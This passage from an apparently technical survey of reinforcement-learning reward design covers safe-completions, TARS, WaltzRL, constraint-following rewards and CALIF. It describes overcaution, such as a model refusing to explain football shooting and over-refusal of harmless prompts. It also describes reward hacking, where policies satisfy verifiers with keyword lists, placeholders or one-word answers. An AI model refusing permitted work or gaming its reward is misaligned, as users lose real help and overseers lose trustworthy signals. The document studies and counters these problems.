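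One experiment comes close to testing joint scoring. Using a smaller policy, the researchers removed the helpfulness score from safety-related prompts and kept it on all others. The policy then answered 91.3% of harmless prompts, down from 93.7%, and the share of safe answers hardly changed. Each figure has a standard error of more than one percentage point, so the drop could be due to chance. The rules for harmless prompts already favoured complete answers, which left less for the helpfulness score to add. The researchers counted refusals and unsafe answers but did not rate how well the answers read, so they would have missed a loss of fluency.

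### Safe-completions

OpenAI later moved to a reward in which helpfulness counts only to the extent that the answer is safe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which OpenAI used to train GPT-5. It first shows a weakness in o3, an earlier OpenAI model that had learned when to refuse. When two prompts asked for the same technical details about igniting a fireworks compound from a distance, o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one with more suspicious wording.

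In the new training, OpenAI judges the model's answer instead of the user's apparent intent, and it rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to match. The policy now depends on whether the answer would make harm materially easier, rather than on whether the user asked for instructions for wrongdoing. For example, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not detailed instructions. It should still refuse if the user states an intention to cause harm.

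Training starts with supervised examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a partial answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. During reinforcement learning, two reward models then score each final answer:

- The *safety score* $s$ is 1 if the answer fully complies with the policy and 0 for a severe or definite violation. Minor or borderline violations fall in between.
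- The *helpfulness score* $h$, also from 0 to 1, covers two kinds of help. *Direct* helpfulness is how well the answer does what the user asked. *Indirect* helpfulness is how well it serves the user's wider goals and well-being, for example through a clear explanation of a refusal or a useful alternative. An answer can get a high $h$ for either kind.

The reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

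Invented scores for a dual-use request show the effect.

| Answer | $h$ | $s$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete operational instructions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| General guidance without dangerous detail | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

A safety reward alone would score the last three answers equally. Multiplying it by the helpfulness reward favors giving as much help as the policy document allows. The effect depends heavily on what the helpfulness model counts as indirect help. If it scored any list of resources highly, the language model could learn to attach one to every refusal, much as Anthropic's early models attached stock reassurance.

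In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, with the same data and architecture apart from the safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides safety training. The test set contained about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, more than half of them about illicit behaviour, and each model answered every prompt four times.

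A reasoning model graded the answers. In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones, except for a small decline on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking scored higher than o3 on safety, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

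The helpfulness gain on malicious prompts partly follows from the grading scale, which gives a bare refusal a 1, safety education a 2 and concrete alternatives a 3. The training reward favoured the same things. The grader also scored helpfulness only for answers it had judged safe. Human reviewers provide better evidence, since they did not see OpenAI's policy and applied their own standards. Three to five reviewers compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without knowing which model had written which answer.

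| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful than its counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled experiment, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when they considered safety and helpfulness together.

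Failures also became less serious. In the controlled experiment, reviewers gave the safe-completion model the lowest safety rating a third less often. On 620 biology prompts, an automatic grader that did not see the policy rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. These percentages cover only unsafe answers, so a model could lower its figure by adding minor failures. But severe failures were also less common with safe-completion training when the researchers counted all answers across the main test set. A likely reason is that a model trained to leave out operational detail reveals less when it misjudges a request.

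The controlled experiment changed the supervised examples along with the reward, so it does not show how much of the improvement comes from multiplying $h$ by $s$. None of the evaluations measured fluency or engagingness separately. Reviewers may have considered readability when they chose the more helpful answer, but they could also have preferred an answer for its content despite worse prose.

### Separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts

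Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used prompt mixing to train a small model with 1.5 billion parameters that reasons in writing before it answers. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, call the method TARS. It first teaches the model to reason about harmful requests using examples from a larger model, then applies GRPO with this reward:

$$r = f \times \begin{cases} r_{\mathrm{safe}} & \text{if the prompt is harmful} \\ r_{\mathrm{task}} & \text{if the prompt is harmless or ambiguous} \end{cases}$$

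The multiplier $f$ is 1 if the model puts its reasoning between the required markers and 0 otherwise, so a badly formatted response gets no reward. For $r_{\mathrm{safe}}$, OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier for harmful content, scores the answer from 0 to 1 in categories such as violence and harassment. The safety reward is 1 if the highest score is below 0.1, and 1 minus that score otherwise. This tolerance leaves the model some freedom to try different answers. For $r_{\mathrm{task}}$, a general preference model called GRM scores the answer, and a sigmoid converts the score to a number between 0 and 1.

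When Kim and colleagues trained on harmful prompts alone, the reward quickly reached its ceiling and the responses became much shorter. The resulting model reasoned that explaining how to shoot a goal in football might encourage someone to injure another player, so it refused and invited the user to ask about the game's rules and techniques instead.

The full method used 2,000 prompts. Between 10% and 90% of them were harmful, depending on the run, and the rest were split evenly between ordinary instructions and *ambiguous* prompts, which sound dangerous but are harmless. A larger share of harmful prompts made the model safer but also made it refuse more and reason less. Including the ambiguous prompts reduced refusals without making the model less safe.

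The researchers also tested whether separate rewards were necessary by using GRM instead of the safety classifier to score answers to harmful prompts. Both approaches reached similar combinations of safety and compliance, but separate rewards covered a wider range, so a developer could choose a safer model that refused more often. This comparison does not test joint scoring, because no answer received both a safety score and a helpfulness score. Kim and colleagues considered a joint reward but judged it harder to build.

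The evaluation and the training used different judges. A classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, checked safety under four kinds of attack. Another evaluator, StrongReject, counted refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming wording. By these measures, TARS balanced safety and compliance better than supervised training or DPO on the same prompts, and better than reinforcement learning without written reasoning. But the compliance measure only records whether the model refused, so a clumsy or incomplete answer counts as much as a good one. Poor text was possible, since a Mistral model that the researchers trained with a different defence sometimes produced gibberish on sensitive prompts.

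A later study by two of the same researchers, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026), gives the reasoning and the final answer separate rewards. Kim and Kumar argue that safety-trained models often decide early to refuse and then use their reasoning only to justify the decision. The two rewards compete, which is meant to make the model examine an ambiguous request more thoroughly before it commits to a safe answer. A third reward, for helpfulness on harmless prompts, keeps the policy from collapsing into refusals. This reward averages the scores of a reward model and an LLM judge.

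When the researchers added the two safety-related scores together and applied the total to the whole response, helpfulness on harmless prompts fell during training. Applying each score only to the part of the response it measured prevented this, and answers to harmful prompts were equally safe under both methods. Wu and colleagues' sentence-level toxicity rewards had a similar advantage, because each reward also applied to the text it measured.

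The final model has 1.5 billion parameters and scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety and compliance. A version whose only safety-related reward was for the final answer scored 0.892, and a TARS model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.909. The combined measure is the quadratic mean of the share of attacks the model resists, $a$, and the share of harmless prompts it answers, $c$:

$$\sqrt{\frac{a^2 + c^2}{2}}$$

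This average can be high even when one component is very low. A model that refused everything would have $a = 1$ and $c = 0$ but still score 0.71. It would score 0 on the F1 score that Mu and colleagues used, which is a harmonic mean. The differences between 0.892 and 0.930 are therefore hard to interpret without the values of $a$ and $c$.

Kim and Kumar averaged the weights of four training runs for both their model and the version with a single safety-related reward. That makes the comparison fairer but leaves only one final model for each method. They again counted refusals with StrongReject, which had no part in the training. They also tested how well the models recover when an attacker tampers with their reasoning. The Moderation API supplied both the safety scores for that test and the training reward, so the result is weaker evidence. The compliance figures again don't measure how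 well the answers read.

### A second model that reviews the answer

WaltzRL, developed by researchers at Meta and Johns Hopkins University, gives each answer one pass-or-fail verdict that covers both unsafe content and over-refusal. In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. One copy answers the user. The other reviews the answer and writes feedback if it finds the answer unsafe or too cautious. The first copy then uses this feedback to revise its answer once.

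An LLM judge labels each answer during training. The answering model gets a reward of 1 if its answer is neither unsafe nor an over-refusal, and 0 otherwise. A refusal counts as an over-refusal only if the prompt is harmless, so a bare refusal of a harmful prompt still gets the full reward. In this respect the method resembles prompt mixing, although the same judge labels every answer. On harmless prompts, a mediocre answer gets the same reward as an excellent one.

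The reviewer's main reward is the answering model's reward after the feedback minus its reward before it. The reviewer gets 1 if its feedback repairs an answer, −1 if it spoils a good one, and 0 if it changes nothing. This reward counts only if the reviewer also labelled the original answer correctly. Without that condition, the reviewer's labels became less accurate during training.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often attacks produced unsafe answers on three sets of prompts, and how often models refused harmless prompts on two others. The averages were as follows:

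| System | Successful attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Original model with a safety filter | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| Two untrained copies working together | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| One model trained on the same reward | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| WaltzRL | 3.7% | 7.6% |

Training one model on the pass-or-fail reward achieved nearly all of the reduction in over-refusal. The reviewer mainly made the system more resistant to attacks. The safety filter made over-refusal worse because it can only replace answers with refusals.

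Almost all of the improvement in over-refusal was on one test set. Refusals on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, fell from 45.3% to 9.9%, but the training had used other prompts from the same collection. On harmless prompts from FORTRESS, which was not used in training, refusals fell only from 6.0% to 5.4%. There was little room for improvement, so this does not show that the training failed to generalise. Resistance to attacks clearly generalised. The attack success rate fell from 39.0% to 4.6% on WildJailbreak, which had supplied training prompts, and from 40.4% to 6.2% on the harmful prompts in FORTRESS.

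WaltzRL training caused little loss of general ability, even though it included no helpfulness data. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 68.0% before training and 68.1% after. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it fell from 34.8% to 33.8%. These tests have fixed correct answers, so they do not depend on the judge that supplied the reward. AlpacaEval, in which an LLM judge compares answers to everyday instructions with those of another model, comes closer to measuring text quality. Its length-adjusted win rate fell from 37.2% for the original model to 35.3% for WaltzRL. With an untrained reviewer it was 32.2%, probably because that reviewer intervened on 42.6% of these ordinary prompts, compared with 6.7% after training.

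This doesn't mean that a harmlessness reward is safe to use alone. WaltzRL's training data left out ordinary requests for help but included borderline harmless prompts, and the reward penalised refusing them. Anthropic's 2023 run without helpfulness data had no such penalty, and its model became steadily more evasive. WaltzRL's training also included a KL penalty, which may have helped preserve the original model's abilities. The AlpacaEval scores may partly reflect awkward prose, but the researchers did not report fluency or engagingness separately.

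### Scoring clarity along with safety

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, rewarded meaningfulness, a quality closer to coherence, and reported it in their results. Their reward model, trained on human ratings, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety. They averaged the four scores and used GRPO without a KL penalty to train three sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model. All the training prompts were attempts to provoke unsafe answers, with no ordinary prompts mixed in.

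| Score for the smallest model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Meaningfulness | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Actionability | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Safety | 0.42 | 0.70 |

All four scores rose, but the same model produced them and supplied the training reward, so a policy that had learned to exploit that model's mistakes would show the same improvement. Exploits are a particular risk with an average like this one, because a dangerous answer that is polite, clear and easy to act on can still get up to three quarters of the maximum reward.

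Li and colleagues compared their trained model only with the untrained one, so the results do not show what the meaningfulness score contributed. To find out, they would have needed to train a second policy without that score and have people, or a model not used in training, compare the two policies' answers. They would also have needed to test harmless prompts, because a model trained only on attacks could have become more polite and coherent while refusing ordinary requests.

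## Rewards for following output constraints

Users often set *output constraints* on a model's response, such as using a word five times, staying under 200 words or ending every sentence with an emoji. A program can check constraints like these, so they are easy to turn into a reward. Training on such rewards makes models much better at obeying constraints, but as with harmlessness, a response can earn the full reward without being useful.

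### From a rule to a reward

Each constraint starts as a template, such as one that asks for a given word to appear a given number of times. The training program fills in the word and number, adds the finished sentence to an ordinary request, and passes the word and number to a short function. If the rule is to use "river" five times, the function returns 1 if "river" occurs exactly five times in the response and 0 otherwise.

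Pyatkin and colleagues trained on 29 new constraint templates and 25 from IFEval, an older benchmark. They attached up to six constraints to a request and kept a list of contradictory pairs so that the program would not combine them. For testing, they wrote a separate benchmark, IFBench, with 300 prompts and 58 constraint types not used in training. One of these forbids consecutive words from starting with the same letter. IFBench therefore tests whether a policy can follow unfamiliar constraints, while IFEval mostly tests constraints it was trained on.

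When a prompt has several constraints, the simplest reward is a weighted sum:

$$V = \sum_i w_i\,v_i(y)$$

Here $v_i(y)$ is 1 if the response $y$ satisfies rule $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the rule's weight. If the weights are equal and add up to 1, $V$ is the share of rules that $y$ satisfies. Partial credit lets GRPO learn even when no sampled response satisfies every rule, whereas an all-or-nothing reward would be 0 for all of them.

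Writing the verifiers by hand limits the variety of constraints, so some developers have language models write the code. Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *STAIF* for about 31,000 instructions in Chinese and English. They checked samples by hand and regenerated the code if its accuracy was below 95%. The final verifiers for about 1,000 constraints were 96.3% accurate. An average instruction in their data has about four constraints that code can check, so if errors are independent, roughly one instruction in seven has at least one faulty verifier, which may reward the policy for breaking a constraint.

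Code also can't check a constraint such as "in an encouraging tone". Hong and colleagues first train the model to prefer responses that meet such constraints. Their later reinforcement learning stage rewards only the constraints that code can check, so its reward does nothing to preserve what the model learned in the first stage. *VerIF* (2025) scores both kinds during reinforcement learning, using code for the exact constraints and a reasoning model for the rest.

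### Better compliance, worse answers

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced this kind of training for constraints and for mathematics problems with known answers. A correct response earned 10 points and an incorrect one 0, and the final run for the 8-billion-parameter model had a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.05$. With rewards that large, this penalty is as weak as $\beta = 0.005$ with a reward of 1. The gains were small and so were the losses in other abilities, partly because the developers tested the model every 100 steps and picked a version that did well overall. Some runs scored higher on IFEval but tended to do worse on other tests. Average scores also usually fell as policies moved further from the starting model.

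Pyatkin and colleagues trained the same starting model much harder on constraints alone. The table includes AlpacaEval 2, a judge-based test on everyday requests. The last row shows a remedy they also tested.

| Training of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Original *Tulu 3* recipe | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| Constraint rewards only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
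| Constraint rewards and a reward-model bonus | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training on constraints alone raised the IFBench score by 19.1 points, so a good deal of the skill carried over to new constraints. The largest gain was on constraints about individual words, where the share of constraints the model followed rose from 7.0% to 48.1%. However, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell by more than a third. AlpacaEval's prompts don't have constraints added to them, so the model's responses to ordinary requests had also become worse. Scores on tests with fixed answers hardly dropped. The score on school mathematics problems, for example, fell from 84.3 to 83.2.

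The kind of bad text this training produces depends on the rules. The flower-shop prompt described at the start of this article also required at least 972 words, so the policy wrote a long string of keywords. When no rule sets a minimum length, the same kind of training often produces responses of only a few words.

### A bonus above a reward-model threshold

The remedy in the last row of the table uses a general reward model as an auxiliary reward. If $V$ is the verifier reward and $S$ is the reward model's score, the total reward is

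$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is close to the reward model's average score. A good answer that breaks every rule earns no bonus, so the policy can't do well by ignoring the constraints.

The threshold also limits how much the policy can gain by exploiting the reward model, because a score of 20 earns the same bonus as a score of 8. This may be why the method worked better than one tested earlier in *Tulu 3*, which added the reward model's raw scores to the verifier reward. The results were noisier and worse than with the verifier alone, although the experiment covered only mathematics problems.

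With the bonus, the policy's AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, most of the way back to 33.5. But its IFBench score was only 30, so it had lost more than three quarters of its gain on unfamiliar constraints. It kept nearly half of its gain on IFEval, whose constraints were in the training data.

The size of the bonus may explain some of the lost gain. Passing the threshold is worth 1.5 points more than failing it. If each rule is worth one point, a good answer that obeys two of three rules earns 3, while a list of keywords that obeys all three earns 2.5. The policy can therefore raise its reward by breaking a rule to write a better answer. Pyatkin and colleagues didn't test other bonus sizes. Lighter training may also account for some of the loss. The run with the bonus sampled 8 responses per prompt instead of the usual 16, and they report its results after 1,100 steps, while their runs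 typically lasted about 2,000.

### Checking the intent of the request

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), a group in Shanghai, found the same problem with different models and used a different remedy. *IFDECORATOR* gives the example of a prompt that asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets. A verifier that checks only for the brackets accepts the literal text "<<title>>" as correct.

Their remedy, *IntentCheck*, uses an LLM judge to work out what the user wants and decide whether the response provides it. A response earns 1 point if it passes this check and obeys every constraint, and 0 otherwise. To prevent too many groups from scoring all zeros, they kept only prompts that a 32-billion-parameter model had answered correctly one to four times in eight attempts.

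To detect reward hacking, the researchers wrote *trip wires*, which are prompts that invite known shortcuts, such as copying a placeholder or repeating one letter to reach a required length. The *hack rate* is the share of these prompts on which the response matches at least one known shortcut. The trip wires play no part in the reward, so training does not teach the policy to avoid them, but they can only detect shortcuts that the researchers thought of.

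When Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with code checks alone, the hack rate reached 65.74%. Adding a KL penalty did not keep it low. They report that IntentCheck lowered the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%, but don't make clear which model had the 14.53% rate. A 7-billion-parameter judge reduced hacking almost as much as the 32-billion-parameter one.

Training with IntentCheck raised the model's IFEval score from 72.64% to 83.73%. A version trained without IntentCheck scored 90.0% but hacked the reward far more often, so the worse model scores higher on IFEval. The average over 12 general tests barely changed, from 66.95 before training to 67.18 after. When the 7B model judged its own responses, that average fell to 64.70.

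These results suggest that an intent check can preserve more of the constraint gain than the reward-model bonus did, but the two studies are hard to compare because Guo and colleagues did not report AlpacaEval 2 or IFBench. Their 7B model's score rose from 18.32 to 30.72 on WildBench, a set of everyday requests, but the model used as the judge also supplied the training reward. On FollowBench, which tests more open-ended constraints and uses GPT-4o as a judge, the score rose less, from 52.0% to 56.1%. The score on FollowBench's instructions about content fell from 57.6% to 48.8%.

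### The same trade-off in released models

The problem also shows up in models that people use. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested current frontier models on IFBench. Verifiers measured *constraint satisfaction*, the share of prompts on which a response obeyed all the rules. Three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated *response quality*, how well each response answered the request with the constraints removed, from 1 to 10.

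Models that satisfied more constraints tended to write worse responses. In a second comparison, every model did well on the requests alone, and adding the constraints lowered quality most for the models that followed them best, so the difference wasn't due to weaker ability to answer questions. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 for an explanation without a constraint. When the prompt also asked for exactly five numbers in the response, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which satisfies the constraint, but the judges gave it 2.00.

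OLMo 3, a family of openly released models, provides better evidence about the effect of training than comparisons between different companies' models, which differ in many other ways. Its developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning that included constraint rewards. In all three matched pairs, the later version obeyed more constraints but wrote lower-quality responses. This doesn't prove that the constraint rewards caused these changes, because the training also covered other tasks.

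### What the verifier reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show what is missing. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the constraints and $y$ the response. The probability of a response given both the request and the constraints is

$$p(y \mid x, c) = p(y \mid x)\cdot\frac{p(c \mid x, y)}{p(c \mid x)}$$

The denominator is the same for every response, so the best response maximises

$$\log p(c \mid x, y) + \log p(y \mid x)$$

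The first term is high if the response obeys the constraints, which a verifier checks. The second is high if the response is a likely answer to the request without the constraints. The verifier reward leaves out the second term, so during training a response can become a very unlikely answer to the request without losing any reward.

The formula doesn't yet give a usable reward. A long answer has a tiny total probability even if every word is natural. For example, a 150-token explanation with a probability of 0.22 per token has a log-probability of about −227. A one-token answer with a probability of 1 in 100,000 has a log-probability of −11.5, so the total would strongly favour the useless answer. Yoon and colleagues therefore use the average over the response's tokens, measured with the frozen reference model:

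$$\ell(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

By this measure, the explanation scores −1.5 and the one-token answer scores −11.5. However, like the likelihood-based fluency rewards described earlier, this average can favour repetition.

Their method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), rewards a range of likelihoods instead of the highest possible one. Before training, the reference model writes two responses for each prompt. It writes $y_0$ with the constraints in the prompt and $y_1$ without them. CALIF then scores both as answers to the request alone, which gives $\ell_0 = \ell(y_0)$ and $\ell_1 = \ell(y_1)$. Normally $\ell_0$ is lower, because the constraints make the text less natural. The reward for a new response depends on where its own $\ell$ falls:

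$$r = \begin{cases} V & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ V + \alpha & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } V > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

Here $V$ is the share of rules obeyed and the bonus $\alpha$ is 0.1. A response in the middle range that breaks every rule also earns 0. Below $\ell_0$, a response fits the request less well than the untrained model's attempt, so it gets no bonus. Above $\ell_1$, it is more predictable than a natural, unconstrained answer, which suggests the policy is exploiting the likelihood measure.

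Suppose a prompt has five rules, $\ell_0$ is −1.6 and $\ell_1$ is −1.1. Four possible responses would earn the following rewards:

| Response | Rules obeyed | $\ell$ | Verifier reward | CALIF reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5 of 5 | −1.4 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Keywords only | 5 of 5 | −5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Full answer | 3 of 5 | −1.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| One phrase repeated | 5 of 5 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |

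Keywords alone still receive a higher reward than a full answer that breaks two constraints. Yoon and colleagues' training prompts have at most five constraints, so breaking one lowers the reward by at least 0.2, which is more than the bonus can add. The bonus therefore mainly affects which response scores higher when both obey the same number of constraints. The reward-model bonus of Pyatkin and colleagues, by contrast, may be large enough to make up for a broken constraint.

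If $\ell_0$ is higher than $\ell_1$, there is no middle range, and CALIF gives the verifier reward for $\ell$ up to $\ell_1$ and 0 above it. This could be a problem for constraints that require the model to repeat the request word for word, which are among the training templates that Pyatkin and colleagues released. Copied text is easy to predict after the first few words, so a correct copy may have an $\ell$ above $\ell_1$ and get a reward of 0.

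### Results with CALIF

Yoon and colleagues trained five model configurations: Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without written reasoning, and Tülu 3 8B. They used about 95,000 prompts and GRPO with a small KL penalty. They trained two versions of each configuration with matching settings, one on the verifier reward alone and one with CALIF. The table shows average results on IFBench, where GPT-5.6 Sol rated response quality.

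| Training | Constraint satisfaction (0–100) | Response quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Verifier reward alone | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

CALIF kept the original response quality but only about 43% of the improvement in constraint satisfaction. GPT-5.6 Sol preferred CALIF's responses to those of the verifier-only models 78.1% of the time, counting ties as half. It judged each pair in both orders.

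One prompt asked for definitions of four musical forms in a list marked with "!?!?" instead of bullet points. The untrained model wrote reasonable definitions but ignored the format (quality rating 5). The verifier-only model put the marker in front of each name but defined none of the forms (rating 1). The CALIF model used the marker and gave the definitions (rating 6).

Verifier-only training lowered quality most on constraints about individual words. The untrained models struggled most with these constraints, and training brought the largest gain in satisfying them. The responses also became much shorter. CALIF didn't shorten responses in this way.

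The researchers also used three benchmarks that score a response against the whole instruction, including requirements that simple code can't check. These gave nine measures for each of the five configurations. CALIF improved on the untrained model in 40 of the 45 comparisons, and verifier-only training did so in 14. Nine of those 14 improvements came from the two configurations that reason in writing, so verifier-only training may harm these models less. Three of CALIF's five failures were small declines in usefulness and factual accuracy, which it was meant to protect.

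For Tülu 3 8B, CALIF reached 29.8 on IFBench, about the same as the 30 that Pyatkin and colleagues got with their reward-model bonus from the same starting model. Yoon and colleagues did not test the original reward-model bonus themselves, and the tests used different settings, so small differences would mean little. But the similar scores suggest that CALIF's advantage, at least for that model, may be lower compute use rather than a better trade-off. It doesn't need a separate reward model or judge, and each new response takes at most one extra pass through the reference model.

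No outside group appears to have replicated CALIF, which dates from October 2026. Hamish Ivison, one of its authors, also worked on the study by Pyatkin and colleagues. The evidence for the problem itself is more independent, because Guo and colleagues found it with their own data and measure of hacking.

### Which parts of the reward matter

To test the design of CALIF, Yoon and colleagues changed one part at a time while training the smallest model without written reasoning.

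| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average $\ell$ | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Verifier alone | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| Verifier plus direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

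The **direct likelihood bonus** added $\alpha e^{\ell}$ to the reward of any response that obeyed at least one rule, so more predictable text always earned more. The policy learned to write long, repetitive responses. Only 17.7% of their two-token sequences were distinct, compared with 71.3% for the untrained model. Quality fell even lower than with the verifier alone. A small bonus was enough to cause this, since raising $\ell$ from −1.50 to −0.68 adds less than 0.03 to the reward.

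**Removing a bound.** Without the lower bound, only text that is too predictable loses its reward, so responses get the bonus however badly they fit the request. The policy then moved even further from natural text than it did with the verifier alone. Without the upper bound, the policy wrote longer and more predictable text, and quality fell by about half a point. The damage was smaller than with the direct bonus, probably because a response gains nothing more from predictability once it has passed $\ell_0$.

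**Noise in the bounds.** Each default bound depends on a single sampled response, so luck could affect it. The researchers also set a narrower and a wider range using averages over eight sampled responses of each kind, with a margin for error. Constraint satisfaction was 28.67 with the narrower range and 30.67 with the wider one, and quality stayed between 4.00 and 4.04, so the method doesn't seem to need precise bounds.

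**Size of the bonus.** CALIF raised constraint satisfaction and preserved quality at every value of $\alpha$ the researchers tried, from 0.001 to 1. A bonus as small as 0.001 probably has an effect because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns the bonus into full-sized advantages when all the responses to a prompt obey the same number of rules.

**A stronger KL penalty.** The researchers also trained on the verifier reward alone with seven values of the KL coefficient $\beta$ between 0 and 0.05. Higher values preserved more quality but reduced the gain in constraint satisfaction. At $\beta = 0.05$, quality was 3.98, the same as before training, but constraint satisfaction was only 23.00, less than one point above the untrained model. CALIF reached 28.78 with about the same quality, and it also worked without a KL penalty.

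The two methods use the reference model differently, which may explain the result. A KL penalty measures how likely the response is given both the request and the constraints, so a bare list of keywords is fairly likely when the prompt requires those keywords. CALIF measures how likely the response is given the request alone, which makes the same list very unlikely.

All the variants used a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers repeated each evaluation three times, but that doesn't show how much the results would vary if they repeated the training. The differences between 28.67 and 30.67 may therefore mean little. The fall in quality from about 4 to about 2 is probably too large to be due to chance.

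### Using a judge for the bonus

An LLM judge could measure quality more directly than likelihood does. Yoon and colleagues tested this by giving a bonus of 0.1 to responses that obeyed at least one rule and scored above the judge's average. The judge was the untrained policy in one version and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a stronger model, in the other.

| Bonus | Tülu 3 8B: constraints | Tülu 3 8B: quality | Qwen3-4B with reasoning: constraints | Qwen3-4B with reasoning: quality |
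|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALIF | 29.78 | 5.23 | 43.33 | 4.95 |
| Policy as its own judge | 28.11 | 4.64 | 39.33 | 5.23 |
| Stronger judge | 26.89 | 5.43 | 41.00 | 5.32 |

Training with the judges led to higher quality ratings than CALIF in three of the four comparisons. This was to be expected because the judges in training used the same instructions as the judge in the evaluation. CALIF did better on most other measures. Out of 11 measures, including the two in the table, it beat both judge-based versions on 10 for Tülu 3 and on 7 for Qwen3. Some of the differences for Qwen3 were smaller than the variation between repeated evaluations.

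This is evidence only against the particular judges and bonus used in the experiment. Yoon and colleagues did not test IntentCheck, which also uses a judge but requires a response to pass before it can earn any reward. A judge can also catch factual errors in fluent text that the likelihood measure may miss.

### Do the ratings punish correct answers?

The quality ratings could exaggerate the damage because the judges see the request without the constraint. They rate the response on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. If the constraint is to choose one of several options and give no explanation, the correct response is a word or two, which a judge will probably mark down for lack of depth. Three of IFBench's constraints require the model to copy text instead of answering the request, so a policy that learns to obey them will also get lower ratings.

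This could explain part of the pattern among frontier models, since even a perfect model would lose some quality points by obeying every constraint. It may also favour CALIF, which assumes, as the judges do, that a good response should look like an answer to the request without its constraints.

However, the objection can't explain all of the decline. Yoon and colleagues looked separately at prompts where a model had obeyed the constraints both before and after training. Verifier-only training lowered the ratings on these prompts by 1.26 points on average, even though the untrained model had shown that better answers were possible within the same rules. For example, when asked to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times, the untrained model gave a clear explanation that was rated 7, while the verifier-only model answered with the single word "config". With CALIF,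 ratings on prompts where the model obeyed the constraints both times changed by only 0.01 points on average.

On prompts where the model broke the constraints before training and followed them afterwards, ratings fell by 2.05 points with the verifier alone and by 0.28 with CALIF. Strict constraints may have made some of the loss unavoidable. This comparison is less reliable because the two methods learned to follow the constraints on different prompts, and CALIF may have succeeded mostly where the constraints left room for a full answer.

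Other measures avoid the problem. The AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on requests without added constraints, where no such constraint required a short answer. The trip wires of Guo and colleagues detect specific shortcuts, such as copied placeholders, and don't penalise a response for being short. A more direct test would show human raters the full prompt, including its constraints, and ask them to compare only responses that obey every rule. Neither Pyatkin and colleagues nor Yoon and colleagues collected such ratings, so it is unclear how much of the measured loss in quality a user would notice.

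## Rewards for faithfulness to a source

Users often want a model to rely on a particular text, for example when it summarises an article or answers a question from search results. A *faithfulness reward* scores a response by how much of it the text supports. As with constraint rewards, the model can earn a high score with a response that is little use to the reader.

### Why fewer claims score higher

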